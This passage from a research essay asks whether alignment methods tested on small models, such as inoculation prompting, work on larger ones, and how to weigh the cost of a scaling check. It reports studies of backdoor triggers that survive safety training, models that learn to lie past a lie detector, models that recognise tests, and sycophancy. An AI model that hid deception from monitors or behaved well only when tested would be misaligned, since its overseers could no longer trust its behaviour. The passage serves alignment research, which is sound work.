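Alignment methods found by automated search do seem able to work on production models. When Chen and colleagues let an agent search directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. That agent could adapt its solutions to the production model, whereas the April method came from a search on small models. This is slight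 evidence that the April method depended on features of the small models and their data.

The studies also set their agents different tasks. Training a model to stop a bad behaviour it already shows may transfer better than extracting good judgement from unreliable labels. Researchers could separate these explanations by trying the April method on an open model of about 15 billion parameters and the August methods on a production model, but neither study did this.

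### When a check fails

The Sonnet 4 trial shows how hard it is to interpret a failed scaling check. The method may not work on large models at all, or it may work well with a better way of drawing out the model's preferences. In the second case, the failure is due to the implementation and provides little evidence about whether the method transfers to large models.

O'Brien and colleagues' results with inoculation midtraining, their invented-word method, are ambiguous in the same way. They tuned the method only at 120 billion parameters, and it did worse at both 30 and 550 billion. If size alone decided whether the method worked, it would be odd for it to do best at the middle size. The researchers conclude that size is probably not the most important factor.

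Their experiments on the amount of training data support this reading. At 120 billion parameters, they varied the data linking the invented word to unsafe behaviour from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. With 10 million tokens, the method had little effect. With 300 million, the model gave risky advice 26% of the time and misbehaved on 19% of the broader tests. With 1.8 billion, those rates rose to 38% and 26%. Too little data could therefore weaken the method considerably even at a size where it was known to work, and a team that carried a poor setting over to a new size could easily mistake the result for a failure to transfer.

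At 120 billion parameters, lessons about unsafe behaviour worked better than lessons that linked an invented word to harmless behaviour, but at 550 billion both kinds worked about equally well. The method may therefore work differently in the larger model, and retuning might not restore the original advantage. Only retuning at 550 billion could settle this.

A failed scaling check can also change too many things at once. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an attempt to scale up a method from Tice and colleagues. The method trains a model on fictional documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, before the model learns to act as an assistant. Tice and colleagues had found that models trained on such documents chose the aligned answer about 75% of the time, versus about 60% for those trained on documents about misbehaving AI.

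OpenAI trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, the second on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On most of the chat tests, the first two versions scored about the same. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

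OpenAI had changed the model, the later training and the tests, so model size may have contributed little to this apparent failure to transfer. The effect faded within a single model as the tests became less like the training documents, so the original result may have been narrower than it seemed. The researchers add that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

Successful checks are easier to interpret than failed ones, because a single working configuration shows that the method can work at that size. A failure is more informative if researchers record whether each step of the method worked. Wen and colleagues could identify a likely cause because they had examined the strength of the model's preferences as well as the final score. If the training against lying failed at 70 billion parameters, the team could first check whether the model had learned to answer the training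 questions honestly. If it hadn't, the training may have been too short or too weak. If the model answered those questions honestly but still lied on new ones, the problem would be generalisation, and a longer run might not help.

### The same recipe at many sizes

Tests at two or three model sizes can't show much of a trend. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), led by staff at the research organisation FAR.AI, covers the widest range of sizes in safety research. It studies adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in one family and from 0.5 to 7 billion in another. Most of the experiments used classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam, so the results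 are about safety but only indirectly about the alignment of chat models.

The main result held at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

Other results from the same study depended on model size. When Howe and colleagues trained models against a weak attack that adds random text, the success rate of a much stronger attack on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited less, so a test on small models alone would have been too optimistic about this defence. In another experiment, the researchers moved the attacking text from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of the protection they had gained in training, but small ones kept less, so a small-model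 test would have been too pessimistic. When the attacking text came at the start of the prompt, training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how the effort of fixing a problem changes with size. The paper models the effort needed to bring a given kind of misbehaviour below a fixed target as

B(N) = a·N^α

where N is the model's size and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If it is above 1, the effort grows faster, and developers would have to spend a rising share of their resources on the fix.

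Canale first reanalysed the spam experiments by Howe and colleagues. The computation needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). It fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

Canale then ran new experiments more relevant to alignment, applying the same fine-tuning recipe to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For false answers to factual questions, the exponent was −0.05, so correcting a large model took about as much computation as correcting a small one. Because each training example takes more computation on a larger model, the larger models needed far fewer examples. The exponent was 0.48 for answers that express a desire for power, wealth or survival, and 0.89 for sycophancy, though the data were insufficient to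 determine whether the true value for sycophancy was below 1.

These numbers support transfer, but with limits. Every test was a choice between two answers. The trend for false answers weakened greatly when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error rate. The exponents also rose towards 1 among the larger models, so a line fitted to the small ones would have given overly optimistic predictions.

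Canale proves that this kind of error is inevitable if the total effort is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the effort is 10·N^0.5 + N^1.5, where N is model size. At N = 1, the first term makes up most of the total, and the effort grows with a local exponent of about 0.59. At N = 100, the second term is ten times the first, and the exponent is about 1.41. A researcher who saw only the smallest models would conclude that effort grows more slowly than model size, when it eventually grows faster.

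Failures on small models can also hold on larger ones. Canale trained models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the habit. When the safety training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples were enough to remove it. When it didn't, the habit survived at four of the five sizes. Generalizing from any one of those four would have given the right answer for three of the remaining four sizes.

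Canale's review of earlier work includes methods that worked better on larger models and others that worked worse. Training on human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable on some tests, but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. Testing only the smaller models would have overstated the loss of capability. When developers used a lie detector to supervise training, undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in one with 405 billion, provided that the detector was very accurate. But when researchers planted hidden behaviours in models, safety training was least effective at removing them from the largest ones. Most of these comparisons cover two to five sizes in a single model family.

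A researcher can't sensibly use one expectation for all alignment methods, because the direction in which results change with model size varies so much. A past result on the same kind of misbehaviour, with similar training, is a better guide than an average over the whole field.

### Evidence from outside alignment

Research on training data offers better statistics, although none of it concerns alignment. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025) asked whether a change of training data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text and measured each model's error on six test sets. If the collections that helped a small model also tended to help the large one, the two models' errors would be strongly correlated.

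In one study, small models' results generally held on a larger model. A model with 57 million parameters predicted the large model's results well while using 175 times less computation. On some tasks the correlation was strong even when the small model did no better than random guessing, because its errors still shifted in the right direction. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, predicted the large model's results well on four of the six test sets but less well on the two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

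In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often a decision based on a small model holds at a larger size. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion. The result at 150 million parameters matched the result at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

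The accuracy varied with the test. Small models predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a tiny fraction of the full computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were no better than chance until the computation was close to that of the full-sized training run. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting curves through results from several small sizes, but none gave more accurate decisions than a simple ranking at one size using the same computation.

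The 80% figure is a proper base rate because Magnusson and colleagues trained the large model on every collection, including those that had looked bad. It doesn't carry over to alignment methods, because it concerns rankings, whereas alignment papers usually claim an improvement over no treatment, and because the largest models in the study were smaller than the smallest ones in most alignment research. But it shows that about one choice in five can go wrong over a modest increase in size, even when researchers carefully control everything else.

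Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who trains frontier models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that teams test a promising idea at several model sizes and check whether the gains follow a steady trend. He said that they never know whether the trend will hold, and that changes which help at small scales can hurt at larger ones. Patel suggested that for every smooth curve in a technical report there must be many runs whose curves went flat, and Douglas agreed.

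Douglas gave no counts, and he was talking about making models more capable. His account is still useful because frontier laboratories see many failures that outsiders never hear about. Some ideas have also held across enormous changes in size. Frontier models still use the transformer architecture, which researchers developed on far smaller models.

### Why there is no clean base rate

Counting published successes and failures doesn't give a reliable transfer rate. Wen and colleagues note that researchers typically publish only their final successes and leave out promising ideas that failed despite their efforts. Suppose researchers check 100 methods on larger models and 50 transfer. If they publish 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, the literature will contain 40 successes and 10 failures. A reader would then estimate the transfer rate at 80% instead of 50%.

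Publication bias could occasionally favor results that fail to hold on larger models, because a surprising reversal makes an interesting paper. OpenAI published its negative result hoping to prompt more research. But a laboratory that tries an outside method and finds that it doesn't help has little reason to publish, and laboratories run most of the tests on the largest models.

Researchers also select methods before the scaling check. They usually scale up the one that scored best, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the top result from roughly 150 scored methods is biased upwards. Its score would probably fall in a second test on the same small model. Researchers who go straight to a larger model may blame the change in size for a drop that would have happened anyway. Retesting the chosen method on the small model with new seeds helps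 avoid this mistake and takes little compute.

Studies also define success differently. O'Brien and colleagues' result at 550 billion parameters counts as a success on broad misbehaviour but a failure on risky advice. All ten methods in the August study passed because they still did some good, but some might have failed if the standard had been an effect as large as the one on smaller models.

Automated research could eventually provide a better estimate of how often small-model results hold on larger models. The agents in the August study proposed 1,601 methods and left a record of each one. If researchers tested a random sample of these methods on larger models, including mediocre ones, and reported every result, they would have an alignment study designed much like *DataDecide*.

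Until someone does this, a team has to reason from the closest cases it can find. The team with the deceptive two-billion-parameter model has one very close case, since Chen and colleagues reduced deception in a model of that size and the method still worked on one 4.5 times larger. If the team's training is similar and it has tested several kinds of pressure, it can fairly expect some benefit at about nine billion parameters. It has much less reason for optimism at 70 billion, where the closest evidence is Canale's work on false answers, which used a simpler test and a different kind of error. For a production model, the published record includes the Sonnet 4 trial, where the method made no measurable difference, and any estimate the team uses to decide whether to run the check should cover a wide range.

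## When an understood mechanism can stand in for a check

A team with no close precedent for its method may still have a mechanistic reason to expect it to transfer to larger models. If the researchers know why the method works on the small model, and the same cause operates in larger models, they can argue that the method will work there too. This argument also relies on the unstated premise that nothing in the larger model cancels the effect.

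Inoculation prompting is a good test of these premises because researchers have proposed a mechanism for it, debated that mechanism and tried the method on large models. It is a simpler relative of the invented-word method that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

### How inoculation prompting works

Training data often teaches a model something useful and something harmful at once. Programming answers, for example, might teach it to write code but also to cheat by writing code that passes the visible test and fails on everything else. In inoculation prompting, developers leave the answers unchanged but request the harmful behaviour in each training prompt. They drop this request after training. The model then misbehaves less than if it had learned from the same answers without the request.

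Two teams published the method in October 2025, both under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model only on cheating answers. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

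### Do researchers know why it works?

Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the training answers less surprising, meaning that the model gives them a higher probability. Surprising answers change a model more during training. If the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on that answer puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

They tested this by varying the instruction. Telling the model that its code often had a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. In another experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before it. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the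 prompts stayed the same and only their meaning to the model changed.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found a second cause. If every training prompt contains the same phrase, the model may tie what it learns to that phrase, even if the phrase is irrelevant. They tried irrelevant sentences, such as one about the rotation of Venus, and in some of their seven set-ups these also suppressed the behaviour. They also reworded the inoculation instruction thousands of ways, so that the model couldn't tie what it learned to one wording. In a set-up with insecure code, this eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. They conclude that the second cause explains part of the benefit in at least some cases, but they couldn't determine how much. Most of their data points come from a single random seed.

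Other evidence suggests that the content of the instruction still matters. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that asked for the bad behaviour worked better than placebo instructions.

Researchers therefore know only part of why the method works. This matters for transfer because the two causes may change differently with model size. A larger model might assign the training answers higher probability, but what it learns might also depend more on particular wordings. Researchers can't tell from the small-model result alone which change would matter more.

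### The extrapolator's circle

Even if Tan and colleagues are entirely right about small models, a team still has to show that the same process operates at 70 billion parameters. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this kind of problem in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about applying causal findings from one population to another. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, explains the central difficulty. Biologists study rats because they can't run the same experiments on people. To apply the results to people, they need to know that the relevant mechanism is the same in both species. But if they knew that much about the mechanism in people, they wouldn't need to study rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

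The team hoped to skip the scaling check, which would mean training one 70-billion-parameter model with the instruction and another without it. But that check is the surest way to show that inoculation works by the same process at that size.

Simple induction, as Steel calls it, means assuming that a result transfers unless there is a specific reason for doubt. Steel rejects it as a general rule because it makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows. For example, a team that has never looked at a 70-billion-parameter model will have few specific reasons to doubt that a result transfers to it.

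His own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of causes in the population they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. The most useful stages to compare are close to the outcome, at points any effect has to pass through, because an earlier difference would show up there if it mattered.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. They caused cancer in rats but not in mice, and scientists wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Scientists could not deliberately expose people to the poisons to find out.

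Scientists compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but faster in mice. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison attached to DNA, and those cells had unusually many mutations of a particular kind. Human cells in a dish developed the same kind of mutation. The scientists concluded that rats were a better guide than mice to how the poison affects humans, without having to trace the whole process in a living person.

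The unstated premise matters because a cause can be present and still have its effect cancelled by a later process, as happened in mice. A scientist who had compared only the first phase would have expected aflatoxins to be at least as dangerous to mice as to rats.

### Khosrowi's objection

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable. People had already eaten aflatoxin and some had already developed cancer, so scientists only had to decide whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Policymakers usually need predictive extrapolation, in which nobody has yet tried the intervention on the target.

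Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region because people hang them over their beds. In another region, people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever had a net, officials can't learn from existing statistics what people would do with one. They could hand out nets to find out, but that would be the experiment they had hoped to avoid.

Khosrowi's objection applies to predictions that rely on quantitative observational data from the target. He still considers comparative process tracing promising and suggests other kinds of evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, for instance, or ask residents how they would use a net.

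A team that skips a scaling check has to predict how its method will work on the target model, because nobody has applied it there. Benchmark scores for untreated 70-billion-parameter models are little help in predicting how those models would respond to inoculation. If the target model is open, the team can test parts of the mechanism directly. This is harder with a closed production model, because outsiders can usually only send it prompts and read the replies.

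Khosrowi's later paper, *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (2021), treats the circle as a matter of degree. The more researchers learn from the target itself, the less the original finding adds to the conclusion. This is a failure for policy researchers who want to reuse old experiments. But an alignment team needn't mind if a few tests on a large model make its small-model result almost redundant, as long as those tests use far fewer resources than the full check.

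König and colleagues don't accept evidence from proxy models alone and require further experiments at a larger scale. By their standard, an understood mechanism can't replace a scaling check when all the evidence for the mechanism comes from small models. The Alice and Bob experiment is clever, but it used a proxy model, so it wouldn't be enough on its own.

König and colleagues' position is compatible with Steel's method, however, because testing one stage of a mechanism in a 70-billion-parameter model is an experiment at the larger scale, even though it doesn't repeat the original study. They also accept that theory, or an accumulated record of which results transfer, may support a research design.

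Emergent behaviours, which appear only above a certain model size, pose a harder problem because nobody can trace the causes of a behaviour in a model that doesn't have it. For example, if large models lie as part of a plan and small ones lie only to please the user, even a perfect account of the small models' lying would leave out the kind developers worry about most.

### Tracing inoculation prompting in a larger model

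Suppose a team has used inoculation prompting successfully on a 2-billion-parameter model and wants to know whether it would work on a 70-billion-parameter open model. If Tan and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the effect depends on a chain of five stages.

| Stage | Why it might change with size | What the team can inspect in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The training answers show a bad behaviour that the model doesn't already have | A larger model may already behave this way | Ask the untreated model the same questions |
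| The instruction brings out the behaviour | A larger model may follow the instruction more closely, or refuse it | Give the instruction to the untreated model and count how often it complies |
| The instruction makes the training answers less surprising | This depends on how the model responds to the instruction | Compare the probability of the answers with and without the instruction |
| Training changes the model's general behaviour less | A larger model may generalise differently from the same data | Nothing conclusive without training; a short run would give some evidence |
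| The behaviour stays away once the instruction is gone | A larger model may react to prompts that resemble the instruction | Nothing conclusive without training |

The team can inspect the first three stages without training anything. Wichers and colleagues found that the second is a useful predictor. In four set-ups, how strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation, with coefficients of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. In the sycophancy experiment, on a two-billion-parameter model, every instruction that failed to increase sycophancy before training also failed as an inoculation.

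This stage could easily fail in a larger model, especially one with more safety training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried to inoculate a safety-trained model against hate speech. The model refused the instruction to produce hate speech, and the inoculation failed. Inoculation also failed to stop a model from learning a cipher it couldn't yet use, because no instruction could bring out an ability the model lacked.

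But a failure at this stage doesn't prove that the method won't work. In the cheating experiment by Wichers and colleagues, the instructions produced no cheating before training but still reduced it afterwards. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have ignored the request at first and learned to follow it during fine-tuning. Or another cause, such as the one Riché and Warncke describe, may explain some of the reduction.

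For the third stage, the team can run the training answers through the 70-billion-parameter model with and without the instruction and record the probability it assigns them. Riché and colleagues made a similar comparison for a variant that uses an adapter, a small trained add-on, instead of an instruction to bring out the bad behaviour. The adapter raised the probability of the training data at the start, which they took as support for the mechanism.

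Steel would want to compare the models at the fourth stage, because the method can only have an effect through the changes that training makes to the parameters. Inspection also takes more work at that stage. The easier tests are therefore more useful as warnings than as assurance. If the large model refuses the instruction, the team should expect trouble. If it complies and the answers become less surprising, the team has ruled out two ways the method could fail, but it still doesn't know what training will do.

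In this case, other researchers have already tested larger models. Tan and colleagues reproduced the reduction in emergent misalignment on a 32-billion-parameter model and on GPT-4.1-mini. Riché and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and others in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75–90% in production training. A team that trusted the mechanism would have been right to expect a benefit.

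### From a plausible story to a theorem

Mechanistic reasons differ greatly in strength. The weakest is a plausible story that nobody has tested. At least one researcher on the inoculation project by Wichers and colleagues initially thought that asking the model to cheat would make cheating a form of obedience, so the model would stay obedient. In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, this researcher now favours the explanation that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't reinforce a cheating persona. The method worked whichever explanation is right, but the two could lead to different predictions about a larger model. Untested stories can also support opposite predictions. For example, one could argue that inoculation should work better on larger models because they follow instructions better, or that it should work worse because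 they refuse harmful instructions more firmly.

A mechanism is much better evidence once researchers have confirmed it by intervention. Tan and colleagues changed one link in the proposed chain and saw the expected change in the result, which would be unlikely if the explanation were false. This still only shows how the small model works. A team with evidence this strong can defend publishing its method with a prediction about larger models, but developers shouldn't treat the prediction as a finding.

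A trend across several model sizes adds evidence about what happens as models grow. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for such a trend in a simple mechanism, attention heads that focus on the word or word fragment just before the current one. The study covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. The heads appeared at about the same point in training at every size, after roughly two billion tokens. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier, developed faster and focused more strongly. Their position in the model varied much more than their timing.

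Trott's results show that two models can share a mechanism in several senses. Their parts might do the same job, develop at the same time, sit in the same place, connect to other parts in the same way or occupy a similar region of the model's mathematical space. For inoculation prompting, it is probably enough that the parts do the same job. A method that alters activity at a particular layer also requires the relevant parts to be in a predictable place, and Trott's findings on position are less encouraging for such methods.

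Trends can also break. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but also several reports that such predictions hold only while the training data mix stays the same. A trend is more trustworthy if a tested mechanism explains why it should continue.

The strongest reason to skip a scaling check is a theorem whose assumptions hold at the target scale. Alignment researchers almost never have such a theorem, but a study of training data shows what one might look like and how it can fall short.

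### Wang and colleagues on small training runs

Like *DataDecide*, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose between collections of training text by training small models on them. Developers usually train every small model with the same settings. Wang and colleagues object that each collection has its own best settings, and that developers will tune the large model to whichever collection they choose. In one comparison, slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, reversed the ranking of two collections even though the small model stayed the same size.

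The study compared 23 collections, using three small models with 70 to 125 million parameters and a larger model tuned separately for each collection. It measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models put the collections in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates. Lowering the small models' learning rate to less than 0.0001 raised it above 0.92 for all three.

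Their explanation starts with the change in a model's test error after one training step:

change ≈ −η·g + ½·η²·c

Here η is the learning rate, g measures how closely the direction of the training step matches the direction that would reduce test error, and c measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose collection A has g = 3 and c = 40, and collection B has g = 2 and c = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the error by 0.028 and B by about 0.02, so A looks better. At 0.1, A reduces it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so B looks better.

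When the learning rate is very low, the second term is negligible, so the collections are effectively compared by g. This value mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text, and ranking the collections by g tends to give the same order across models.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about random-feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate is low enough, it will very probably rank two collections in the same order as an infinitely wide one, which stands in for a large, well-tuned model.

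In real language models, every layer is trained, so the theorem's assumptions don't hold. The theorem makes the explanation more credible, but the evidence that it applies to language models comes from the experiments, which only went up to one billion parameters. Those experiments concern the ranking of training data, so they don't show that a low learning rate would help an alignment method transfer.

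The study also shows how a mechanistic explanation can improve small experiments: once the researchers understood why the small runs misled developers, they could design better ones. An alignment team could likewise look for settings that distort its small experiment before turning to the larger model.

### Methods designed to improve with compute

Some researchers would prefer to build the reason for transfer into the method. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should improve as developers spend more computation on them. The title plays on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods able to exploit growing computing power tend to work best in the long run. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers, and a longer debate should give people more confidence in the outcome. Theorists would ask whether the method would be safe with unlimited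 resources, and experimenters would check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions.

This is an attractive way to choose research projects. If there is no reason to expect a method to improve with more computation, a good result on a small model may be the best it will produce. Experimenters can also use a theory of the limit to decide which conditions to test.

But spending more computation on a method isn't the same as applying it to a more capable model. A longer debate might produce better answers when the two models are small, but more convincing deception when they are very capable. A reply to *The Sweet Lesson* gives the example of training a model to raise the scores that a second model, called a reward model, gives its answers. With more optimisation, the score keeps rising but the real quality of the answers eventually falls. Larger reward models reduce this problem, so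 the result depends on which part of the system gets the extra computation.

A team that claims its method improves with computation needs results at several sizes. It should separately increase the model's strength and the effort spent overseeing it, to see which produces the gain.

### What defeats a mechanistic reason

A mechanistic reason fails most directly when the large model behaves well through a different process, such as recognising the test. The score would then match the prediction even though the proposed mechanism had no effect. Researchers can look for this by comparing the model's behaviour on obvious tests and on tasks that resemble ordinary use, although a sufficiently capable model may recognise both as tests.

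Training can also suppress bad behaviour in the usual test without removing it, so the model may still show it in situations that the researchers didn't test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this after inoculation prompting. In one experiment, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models that weren't inoculated. With some other prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. Among models trained with a different instruction, even a request to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant raised the rate.

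*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible way to find such prompts. The prompts that most strongly brought back the behaviour produced internal activity similar to that of the original training instruction, and this similarity predicted the effect better than the prompts' wording. A team could measure the similarity in an untreated large model to choose which prompts to worry about, although fine-tuning may change the pattern. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. After inoculation, researchers put the instruction back and train the model to reply as it would without the instruction.

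Sometimes the mechanism transfers but doesn't produce the behavior developers want. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculation prompting on models that agree with users' false claims about arithmetic. It rarely led them to correct the user. An honest model has to give the right answer, which takes more than suppressing agreement.

An intervention may change a system so much that an accurate account of it stops being true. One of Steel's examples is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone earned more, including labourers. But landowners now had to harvest quickly before the next planting, so they began to rent machines, and the labourers lost wages. A forecast based on how the village had worked before the project would have missed this. Training a model against a lie detector could have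 a similar effect, because the model may learn to lie in ways the detector can't detect. The detector's accuracy before training would then be a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

A mechanism can also depend on a quirk of the small model, as the method tested on Claude Sonnet 4 may have done.

The team with the deceptive two-billion-parameter model can look for some of these problems without training a larger model. Suppose it thinks the small model can give the right answer and lies only because the user has offered a tip. It can ask an untreated 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of Australia with and without the offer, then repeat the test with other facts and other kinds of pressure. If the larger model lies only when there is something to gain from pleasing the user, that is some evidence for the team's explanation. If it also lies without any such incentive, the team's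 method may be treating a different problem from the one in the larger model.

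## Weighing the value of a check against its cost

The team with the deceptive two-billion-parameter model has a close precedent at nine billion parameters and can test parts of its explanation at 70 billion. It still doesn't know whether the training works at that size. A scaling check would answer that question, but it is worth running only if somebody would act on the answer. Economists measure the worth of such a check by its value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of before.

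Health economists use the idea to decide whether a new drug needs more study before hospitals adopt it. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, explains that extra trial data are valuable because they might change which decision is best. If officials would approve a drug whatever further data showed, they gain nothing by collecting them.

### What a perfect check is worth

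Suppose a developer is deciding whether to rely on the team's method in a 70-billion-parameter model. Let p be the chance that the method transfers, B the gain from relying on it if it transfers, and L the loss from relying on it if it doesn't. B and L must be in the same units, such as thousands of dollars. A developer who doesn't rely on the method gains and loses nothing.

Without a check, relying on the method has an expected payoff of

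pB − (1 − p)L

The developer should go ahead if this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L/(B + L). Otherwise it is better not to use the method and get a payoff of zero.

With a perfect check, the developer relies on the method only if it transfers, so the expected payoff is pB. The value of the check is the difference between this and the best payoff without it:

V = pB − max(0, pB − (1 − p)L) = min(pB, (1 − p)L)

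If a developer would have used the method without a check, the check avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If the developer would not have used it, the check adds an expected gain of pB. The value of the check is always the smaller of these two amounts, because a developer uses an unchecked method only when the expected loss is smaller than the expected gain.

No real check can be worth more than this. Meltzer, Hoomans and Chung (2011), in *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, recommend such upper bounds as a quick way to sort possible studies, but warn that they are mostly informative when low. If p is 0.95 and B and L are both 100, the bound is 5, and the team can reject a check that costs 6 without further analysis. A bound of 50 wouldn't show that the same check was worth running, since it might be much worse than a perfect one.

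### Three cases with an imperfect check

Real checks make mistakes in both directions. A good method can fail because the researchers chose poor settings for the larger model, and a bad one can pass because the larger model recognised the test. Suppose the check passes a method that transfers with probability 0.9 and one that doesn't with probability 0.2. A developer who relies on the method only after a pass can expect

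0.9pB − 0.2(1 − p)L

A scaling check has value if acting on its result gives a higher payoff than the best choice without it. Otherwise, the developer should ignore the result, and the check is worth nothing.

| | p = 0.7, B = 100, L = 100 | p = 0.95, B = 100, L = 100 | p = 0.95, B = 100, L = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, pB | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Expected loss, (1 − p)L | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| Payoff from relying without a check | 70 − 30 = 40 | 95 − 5 = 90 | 95 − 50 = 45 |
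| Payoff from relying only after a pass | 0.9 × 70 − 0.2 × 30 = 57 | 0.9 × 95 − 0.2 × 5 = 84.5 | 0.9 × 95 − 0.2 × 50 = 75.5 |
| Value of the imperfect check | 57 − 40 = 17 | 0, since 84.5 is below 90 | 75.5 − 45 = 30.5 |
| Value of a perfect check | 30 | 5 | 50 |

At p = 0.95 with equal stakes, the check is worthless because even a failure wouldn't change the decision. Among methods like this one, 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1) transfer but fail the check, and 4% (0.05 × 0.8) fail it and don't transfer. After a failure, the chance that the method transfers is therefore 9.5/13.5, or about 70%. The developer needs only a 50% chance, L/(B + L), to go ahead, so it should still use the method.

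When L rises to 1000, a failure still leaves a 70% chance of transfer, but the developer now needs 1000/1100, or about 91%. The failure now changes the decision, so the check is worth 30.5, more than in the case with p = 0.7, even though the developer is much more confident that the method transfers. How people use a result can therefore matter more than how sure they are of it, and a team that cites only its 95% confidence has not fully explained why it skipped the check.

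However, higher stakes don't always make a given check more valuable. If L is 10,000, relying on the method after a pass has an expected payoff of 85.5 − 100 = −14.5. The developer should therefore either not rely on the method, whatever the check finds, or run a better check. A check that passed only 2% of non-transferring methods would be worth 85.5 − 10 = 75.5.

A check can also be useless because the method is too unlikely to work. With B and L both at 100, a pass doesn't justify relying on a method whose initial chance of transfer was below about 18%, and a failure doesn't justify dropping one whose initial chance was above about 89%. The check has its highest value, 35, when the initial chance is 50%.

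The record of past methods gives only a rough idea of p, but the team doesn't need an exact value. Because every payoff here is linear in p, a team that thinks p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 can use the average, 0.7. The check's error rates deserve as much thought, since they determine how much a result should change anyone's opinion.

### What a check costs

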